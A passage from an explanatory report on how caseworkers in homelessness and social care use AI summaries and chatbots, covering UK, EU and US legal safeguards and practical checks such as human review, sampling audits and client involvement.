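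Whether the safeguards apply depends on what the caseworker did. Under the ICO draft, the person involved should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. They must do this for every decision, not just a sample, and the organisation should keep a record of their involvement. A caseworker who never opened the hospital letter arguably didn't consider the relevant data. If so, the refusal was solely automated, and the council unlawfully denied Walter the safeguards.

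The wording of the Act supports this stricter reading. For the intelligence services, the Act exempts a decision from the rules if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Parliament could have applied that looser test to councils and charities but required meaningful involvement instead. Even so, Walter's solicitor would have to prove how the caseworker spent her time, and the only record might be her click on "approve".

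The council could also argue that the summary didn't decide anything, but the ICO draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what someone does or affect a person's rights. Shoosmiths say European courts have rejected a similar argument in credit scoring, where one company calculated the score and another formally decided. But a score that largely settles whether someone gets a loan is closer to a decision than a summary is, so a court might well treat Walter's case differently.

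Newham's officers review the households that Domus shortlists for a property, but not the ones it leaves out, so for those households the result looks solely automated. A lawyer for the council could reply that missing one flat isn't a significant effect when another may come up next week. That argument would be weaker if the same household missed every flat for a year because its file was out of date.

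The ICO has looked for evidence in recruitment, where many employers described their tools as support for human decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that, according to the regulator, humans often had no meaningful involvement in practice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. Recruitment differs from casework, but both involve sorting large numbers of files under time pressure.

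The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed in May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to take into account. The code probably won't take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*.

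Some data protection rights don't depend on how far the decision was automated. Walter can ask for his personal data, which should include a saved summary about him. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Guidance on AI-Assisted Data Subject Access Requests* confirms that a request is valid even if a chatbot wrote it. If the council's legal ground for using his data is its public task, he can also object, and the council must stop using the data that way unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If a breach of the law harmed him, he can claim compensation from the council or, in some cases, the supplier.

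Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that since June 2026 organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, which includes acknowledging each one within 30 days. A client who is still unhappy can go to the ICO, though someone living in a car can't easily wait for the dispute over how it handles complaints to end. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and have threatened legal action.

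### What the EU AI Act covers and exempts

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems primarily by their purpose, so a caseworker's approval matters much less. Under the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, AI is "high-risk" if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to judge whether people qualify for essential public assistance. Suppliers and users of such systems have extra duties. The reason given in *Recital 58*, on the same site, is that people who apply for social or housing assistance usually depend on it and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of this category.

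The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a system that ranks applicants for social housing as high-risk. It also classifies a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant as high-risk, because the answers influence the decision. If Walter lived in the EU and a caseworker asked a chatbot built for such questions whether his hospital stay affected his claim, the chatbot would probably be high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts such as his age would be exempt if the case handler has to check them.

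Most summaries are exempt. The Commission's examples exempt a tool that summarises medical reports as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. They also exempt a tool that summarises a conversation, because the case handler was there and can check the result. Both exemptions rely on human checks, and the evidence gives reason to doubt those checks. The caseworkers whom Nelson and colleagues interviewed had no time to read whole files, so a required review of the originals could easily be skipped. A worker who was present at a conversation may check the summary properly, but a supervisor who wasn't there and reads it months later can't check it the same way.

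The Act places many of the duties for high-risk systems on the supplier. Shoosmiths explain that it regulates AI as a product, so suppliers must design systems that people can understand, override and stop, and must help users stay alert to automation bias. Some public sector users must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. As passed in 2024, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. That right would help a client whom a model had ranked too low, but not one whose case handler relied on an exempt summary.

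The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed them for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a city that buys a ranking tool in 2026 could use it for almost four years before the duties apply.

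### Hearings in the United States

American law has long protected people who receive benefits, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. The official must base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at that hearing, so the state couldn't rely on a model's summary that the recipient never saw. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho applied the same constitutional principle, due process, to a formula that set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and found the results so unreliable that using them was unconstitutional. The formula was a statistical tool, not an LLM, but the court's reasoning would also apply to an LLM that produced arbitrary cuts.

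These protections are weaker at the points where caseworkers are most likely to use a chatbot. Households can ask for a hearing if the state refuses them SNAP benefits, but a client who never applies because a charity's caseworker wrongly told her she doesn't qualify has no state decision to challenge. *Goldberg* protected people already receiving payments, and someone fiftieth on a housing list has nothing yet for the state to take away. HUD expects local bodies to offer appeals in coordinated entry, but an appeal won't reveal a bad summary unless the household can see what the staff read.

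### What is different for charities

The English right to a homelessness review applies to decisions by a local housing authority. If a charity runs a hostel with its own money and turns someone away, that person can't request this review. They can complain to the charity, and perhaps to the charity regulator, which rarely settles individual disputes. An unapproved chatbot could do as much harm in a small hostel as in a council, but the client would have fewer ways to get the decision corrected.

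A charity's trustees, usually unpaid volunteers, are responsible for how it is run. In England and Wales they must act with reasonable care and skill, which should include asking which AI tools staff use on clients' cases. They owe this duty mainly to the charity, so a client who lost a bed because of a bad AI summary couldn't normally enforce it. Trustees are also further from casework than a council's managers are, and many won't know that the case management system has a new AI summary feature.

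A contract with a public body can provide some of the missing accountability. When a charity assesses homeless people for a council, the council generally remains responsible for the service, and the ombudsman can investigate it. The EU rules similarly cover systems used on behalf of public authorities as well as by them. If two hostels use the same ranking tool, the EU's high-risk duties might therefore apply only to the one working under a council contract. A funder could remove that difference by requiring both to keep records and handle complaints in the same way. A funder that asks only how many people were housed will not learn about those who were turned away partly on a model's advice.

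Data protection law applies to charities and councils alike, so a hostel's clients can also ask for their records and complain about mistakes, but this helps only if the records exist. Suppose a volunteer pastes Walter's notes into a chatbot through her personal account because the charity can't afford a licensed tool. The charity has no contract with the supplier for that account and no copy of the answer, and it may not know that she used the chatbot. When Walter asks for his data, the manager will search the charity's own system and find no AI summary. If the volunteer has since left, the only record of the advice may be in a chat history that the charity can't open.

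## Safeguards and the evidence for them

The cheapest way for a charity to keep a client's notes out of a volunteer's personal chatbot account is to tell the volunteer beforehand what not to paste into it.

### Limits on use

Street Support Network's *AI Policy* (October 2025 version) sets such limits for a small UK organisation that connects people to local homelessness services. Under its traffic-light system, staff can freely use AI for internal drafts based on public information, need a second opinion on anything outsiders will read, and may not enter a real person's details at all. The organisation has also switched off the AI features in its Google email and documents, because these could have processed clients' information without their knowledge.

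A separate list covers what staff must never do with AI. They may not use it to replace direct support or rely on it in an emergency. Concerns about someone's safety must go straight to a person, and staff may not use AI to assess, triage or respond to those concerns.

The rule on decisions is weaker than the ban on personal data. It forbids decisions about individuals "without human input", but a caseworker approved Walter's refusal. The ban would have protected him better, because no model could have summarised his file.

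Street Support Network requires a person to check all AI output before use, with one exception. Its virtual assistant, built on IBM's watsonx, recommends local services directly to people seeking help. The assistant draws only on verified listings, stores no personal data and always refers people to an organisation where a human can give wider advice. Staff review its replies monthly, test it with known scenarios and assess its recommendations every quarter. Because staff could not approve each reply in real time, a client may act on a bad one weeks before a reviewer sees it. This risk is real, since models in the Indiana test often chose the wrong service even from a tidied directory.

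Coyne (2026), in *AI Ethics Recommendations for Case Managers at OLHSA*, recommends a stricter limit on the use of AI in decisions. OLHSA, the Oakland Livingston Human Service Agency in Michigan, helps people with needs from housing to early education. Coyne recommends that its caseworkers never use AI to "make or inform" eligibility decisions. She also advises against AI chatbots at intake and AI notes of any meeting where sensitive matters might come up, since caseworkers can't keep a conversation with a client to safe topics. In her view, paid tools that store data on the agency's own servers reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because the agency still records more personal information word for word than it would without them.

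The word "inform" is hard to apply, because Coyne also encourages caseworkers to ask ChatGPT to explain changes to Medicaid eligibility, with example scenarios. A caseworker who reads the explanation and then advises a client has let AI inform her advice, even if she never typed the client's name. Coyne recommends asking for sources and checking them, so the ban depends on the same checking as every other use of the tool. Coyne also makes an easy and useful suggestion, which is that staff have a model summarise a document they already know well and see whether they agree with the result. This would show them what the tool tends to leave out.

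Neither organisation offers evidence that its rules reduced errors. Such rules take little effort to write, but a strict ban denies staff the kind of help that caseworkers in Los Angeles got with unfamiliar rules. A ban also can't work if staff haven't heard of it. Stone (2025), in *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed and interviewed practice educators, who supervise social work students on placement. None knew of an AI policy at their employer, though some employers may have had one. A few of the educators were trying out AI tools, mostly alone and often covertly.

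Wider surveys also suggest that safeguards are patchy. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 40 per cent of 155 social workers surveyed had used AI with direction from their employer. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* describes a Local Government Association survey from late 2025, which 110 of 151 English councils answered. In children's services, 79 per cent used AI but only 4 per cent had an AI strategy specific to those services. Mondaq calls this gap "a crisis in waiting", which seems overstated because only 7 per cent had no AI strategy at all. Most councils presumably had a general strategy, though that may give a social worker little help with a child's case notes.

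### Grading risk by task, model and setting

Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, propose that an organisation assess each use of AI separately instead of accepting or rejecting AI as a whole. The organisation would ask how sensitive the data are, how much professional oversight the task needs and how badly a mistake could affect a client. The type of model also matters, because one that runs on the organisation's own computer doesn't send records to an outside company.

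Under this scheme, searching a public rule book for the policy on hospital stays would be fairly low-risk, because the request needn't contain Walter's name and his caseworker can read the rule herself. Summarising his medical history is riskier, because the data are sensitive and a mistake could lose him a home. Perron and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as letting a model decide benefit eligibility, child welfare placements or clinical diagnoses on its own. They advise starting with low-risk tasks and moving to riskier ones only after learning how well the checks work.

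The scheme is better than a blanket rule, but it probably underrates the risk of summaries. Its rationale is that summarising is less prone to bias and invention than free writing because the model works from existing text, and that a summary "either captures the key points or misses them". Rickman's results count against the first claim, since Gemma played down women's needs when summarising records that were identical except for gender. The homelessness caseworkers who wrote sample summaries for Nelson and colleagues didn't agree on what the key points were. A charity would do better to grade a summary's risk by the decision that follows it. The same software might summarise the same file for a training session or a housing panel, but only the panel's summary could leave a client without a home.

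Perron and colleagues present a proposal and some of their own experience, but they do not test whether graded organisations make fewer mistakes. A small charity would mainly need to hold a meeting for each new use, ideally with a caseworker present, and another when the software changes.

### Citations, confidence scores and warnings

Other safeguards are meant to help caseworkers judge an answer as they read it. Gosciak and colleagues, who found that caseworkers in Los Angeles couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones, discuss several of these safeguards and have doubts about all of them.

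The most promising safeguard is verbatim citation, in which the chatbot shows the passage of official policy behind its answer. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of approved documents, passes the most relevant sections to the model and has it answer from them. Perron and colleagues say this makes checking straightforward because staff can trace every answer to its source. But an accurate quotation can still mislead if it gives the general rule on hospital stays and the exception appears two pages later. A caseworker could check the quotation against the source and still give a client the wrong answer.

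Gosciak and colleagues note that citations help only caseworkers with the time and motivation to read them, and many of their own participants weren't reading carefully. Earlier research found that citations increase people's stated trust in an answer. Greater trust would help with correct answers, which the Los Angeles caseworkers often rejected, but it could make wrong ones more persuasive. The researchers have begun studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate, but their March 2026 paper gives no results from that work. For a charity that buys a chatbot with citations, the main burden would be the time staff spend reading them, and the charity would also have to keep the document collection up to date.

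A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right. It is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers scored at 80 per cent are correct. A well-calibrated score could help a caseworker judge when to be suspicious, but Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which scores improved trust without improving accuracy, because people and models made similar mistakes. This could easily happen with benefit rules, as the hard questions in Los Angeles suggest. A caseworker who saw a low score would still need a manual or a colleague to find the right answer.

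The researchers also suggest telling staff how accurate the chatbot is overall, but someone has to measure that first, which is difficult for a small charity. The researchers plan to release their 770 questions, so a Californian charity could test a food-benefit chatbot without writing its own questions. A charity working on homelessness in Leeds would need different questions and someone who knew the answers.

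Warnings cost almost nothing to add, which may explain why they are so common. Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier studies that they work, and worry that a warning could also discourage people from following correct answers. Caseworkers using the best chatbots in their experiment made most of their mistakes by not following correct suggestions, so a general reminder that AI can be wrong might have made them less accurate. A specific warning, such as "This tool hasn't been updated since the rules for refugees changed", seems more useful because caseworkers can see from it which answers to check.

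The most cautious suggestion is that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. But an unaided caseworker may also get these questions wrong, so a charity that follows this advice has to provide something better than memory, such as a specialist adviser staff can phone.

### What a reviewer needs

Almost every proposal, including Tracey's memo on housing algorithms, includes human review, which is supposed to catch model errors that the software doesn't flag. Fewer proposals specify what would make the review more than a signature. Bossola, in *When AI gets it wrong*, asks who the reviewer is on a given shift and what happens when that person is off duty. He wants a named owner and a qualified stand-in, both with access to the evidence behind an output and the authority to delay a decision. He also wants managers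 not to judge these reviewers only on how fast they clear work.

Bossola runs a software security company and was writing an opinion piece, not reporting a trial, but he is right that the business case should include checking time. If a summary saves 20 minutes of reading and comparing it properly with the file takes 15, the charity saves 25 hours over 300 cases, not 100. If its manager has already given staff 100 hours of extra work, they will have no time left for the 75 hours of checking.

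The experiments with staff offer indirect support for these conditions. Participants in the hiring experiment largely copied a biased recommendation, whereas child protection teams, who knew things their risk score didn't cover, made better decisions when they had the score. The two studies differed in too many other ways to prove that this extra knowledge explains the different results. Home Office caseworkers have the full interview transcript and the authority to disagree with the summary, yet they reported very few problems. That access and authority may not be enough if an office rewards speed.

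A record of which documents a reviewer opened before clicking "approve" would be better evidence of a proper check than the approval alone, and many case management systems could probably produce one. Staff may reasonably dislike the surveillance, so managers would do well to use the record to find out whether caseloads leave staff enough time for proper checks before using it to discipline anyone.

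Someone also has to take responsibility for the tool as a whole. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports that NHS England requires both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation using it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documents. In its guidance *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025), the British Association of Social Workers similarly asks employers to nominate a senior practice lead for the ethical use of AI. A hostel with six staff can't create such a post, but several charities could share one.

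### Tests a small charity can run

A charity could repeat Rickman's swapped-details test on its own old records, changing the client's gender or nationality, to look for bias that no reviewer would notice in a single case. (Gosciak and colleagues tried a version on people. They varied the age or gender of the client in questions where it made no difference to the answer, and caseworkers' accuracy didn't change significantly.)

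Detecting a modest bias takes thousands of summaries. At the rates Rickman found for Gemma, a charity that tested 50 pairs of records would expect to see the word "complex" about twice in the summaries for men and once in those for women, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the 50 pairs side by side might still expose a glaring omission. Larger tests are a job for the supplier or a national membership body, and charities could ask to see the results before they buy.

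Running the same request several times is much easier, and it addresses the instability that Pokharel and colleagues found in St. Louis. If a model would answer "eligible" in 70 per cent of runs and "not eligible" in the rest, three runs will all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, so the caseworker has a 63 per cent chance of seeing a contradiction. With five runs, the chance rises to 83 per cent. She can do this in a few minutes with no special software, but she should start a new conversation each time so that the model's earlier answer doesn't influence the next one. A contradiction is a good reason to look up the rule, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a model that has learned last year's rule may repeat it every time.

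Perron and colleagues recommend local models mainly for privacy and lower energy use. They report using an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one secure machine to sort batches of 50,000 case notes into categories in 48 hours. They estimate that the same work would take about 2,000 hours by hand at two minutes a note, though that rate gives a figure nearer 1,700. A local model also has an advantage for testing, because it stays the same until someone replaces it. Suppliers, by contrast, revise their products continuously, as Yoo and colleagues note, so test results from a few months ago may not apply to the current version.

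A model that keeps records private can still produce incorrect output. Perron and colleagues say the small Llama matched human accuracy in their earlier work on classifying text, but a model of the same size made many mistakes on longer cases at the Canadian child welfare agency. A charity would also need a suitable computer and someone to maintain it. If nobody on the staff can do that, a commercial supplier whose contract forbids reusing the data may be safer.

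### What 300 clean summaries prove

Perron and colleagues also propose that organisations regularly compare samples of AI output with a person's review. This can reveal errors that caseworkers miss in daily use, but a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a charity picks 300 summaries at random, compares each with the full file and finds no serious error. If a share p of all its summaries had a serious error, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 - p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

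p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A tool that gets one summary in 100 badly wrong would therefore pass the check about one time in 20, so the charity can't rule out an error rate of about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 cases would include badly wrong summaries for 100 clients. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, assuming each check takes ten minutes.

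| Summaries checked, none with a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | Bad summaries in 10,000 | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 500 hours |

The calculation also assumes that the checker spots every serious error. If she misses half of them, the highest plausible error rate after 300 clean checks doubles to 2 per cent. A clean total can also hide a problem in one group. If only 30 of the 300 summaries concern people interviewed through an interpreter, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

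Small samples are much better for exposing a bad tool than for proving a tool safe. In the Home Office's first-stage check, 22 per cent of summaries failed. If the same share of a charity's summaries were unfit for use, checking just 20 would give the charity a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Checking 20 summaries takes little more than three hours, so even a very small charity has time to do it before staff rely on a new tool, and again after each major update.

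### What clients can see and change

Coyne recommends telling clients about AI in simple terms, as part of getting their informed consent. BASW adds that some people won't want AI to handle their information, and that they have a right to see what the organisation records about them, subject to legal limits. Street Support Network describes its use of AI in general terms on its website, but mentions it on a particular document only if the law requires it, if it matters for verification or if someone asks. It cites research that blanket "created with AI" labels can damage trust. This policy is defensible for a newsletter, especially as the organisation keeps clients' data out of AI tools. But it would be a poor rule for a housing assessment, because a client who has never heard of the tool won't ask about it.

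Consent is also weaker when someone needs a bed that night. Walter could refuse freely only if he knew that the caseworker would take notes by hand and that his application would go just as fast. Offering this adds little work if few people refuse, but staff must keep the skill of writing assessments themselves. Another reason to keep that skill, according to BASW, is that writing things down helps a social worker understand a case.

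Before using a summary, the caseworker could read it aloud to the client and ask what was wrong or missing, so that access and correction happen in the same conversation. Walter would have heard the claim that he had no trouble getting about and would have mentioned his falls. Neither BASW nor Coyne reports a trial of this step, although it addresses the omissions that reviewers find hardest to see. At two minutes a client, it would take two hours on a day with 60 walk-ins, so a busy service might use it only for assessments that affect housing or benefits. Some files also contain things that staff can't safely read out, such as a neighbour's report of abuse.

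A say in design would come earlier still, before the tool has summarised anyone. In BASW's *AI, social work and our shared future*, the association describes people who use services as "co-creators of ideas and expectations" for technology. In practice, they seldom decide anything. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools in which users were the group most often involved, yet in none of the projects did they reach the level of decision-makers. (Many of these tools weren't AI, and none was for housing.)

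A charity that buys finished software can't give clients much influence over how it works, because the supplier weighs the charity's requests against those of all its other customers, but the charity can let clients help decide whether to buy the software, which conversations it may record and what the notice to clients should say. Paying half a dozen clients to attend two meetings would cost a small charity far less than buying a tool that people refuse to talk in front of.

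### What official and professional guidance settles

England's education and health departments set out their joint position on 20 November 2026, in the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The non-statutory guidance covers children's and adults' social care. The departments wrote it mainly for councils, but say its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care and related services, which would include many charities. They describe it as a foundation and expect to add more resources.

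According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the departments support the "safe and responsible adoption" of AI. They want a single national reference point with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Ministers present AI mainly as a way to free staff from paperwork.

Their main example, a pilot of an AI tool in Swindon's adult social care service, shows why the checks matter. The tool reduced administrative time by 63 per cent, and the average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half. The assessment conversation fell from 90 minutes to 30, which the department also counts as a saving. Some or all of that time may have been social workers pausing to type, but a shorter conversation may also leave clients too little time to explain what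 they need. An older woman who takes an hour to admit that she can't wash herself may not get to it in 30 minutes. The announcement doesn't report whether the shorter assessments were as complete, or how long staff spent correcting the drafts.

The Department of Health and Social Care had already published advice for care providers in September. *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) requires a member of care staff to check that any care plan AI helped to write is accurate. It also acknowledges that evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised plans is "currently limited". Reviewing plans for accuracy alone won't provide that evidence.

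Providers wanted clearer rules. In October, Lepone (2026) reported in *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* that a charity had called for more support to help providers use AI safely. The November guidance may have met some of that need, but it appeared too recently to tell. Social work's regulator had seen the same problem among employers. Its report *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* found that employers' use of generative AI varied, with some encouraging it and giving guidance, and described its recommendations as increasingly urgent.

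The departments and BASW both want professional judgement to stay central, personal data to stay protected and employers to support staff who use AI. BASW goes into more detail about employers' duties. It says social workers shouldn't have to use a tool without training and clear guidance, and employers should assess its effects on equality and data protection before they adopt it. It also says any time saved should go into work with clients and not lead to bigger caseloads or fewer posts.

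Guidance differs in whether it emphasises the responsibility of the organisation or of the individual worker. Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said in the November announcement that "organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting" the use of AI. BASW tells its members that accountability for using the output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker", and that their liability grows if they use a private device or an unapproved tool. Coyne likewise holds each OLHSA employee responsible for her own work, however much AI was involved. The two positions are compatible in principle, but when an error gets through because a worker had no time to check, she may be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

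BASW asks for scrutiny in proportion to the task, so recommendations drawn from assessment notes need closer checking than the transcript of a routine meeting. BASW doesn't say how much closer, or what a social worker should skip when she can't check everything. Walter's caseworker, with eight files to finish by five o'clock, has to decide that herself. Her employer could settle part of it with a rule, such as requiring her to open the original document behind every fact a refusal depends on. In Walter's case, that would have meant reading one hospital letter. The employer would also have to accept that on some days she will finish six files instead of eight.
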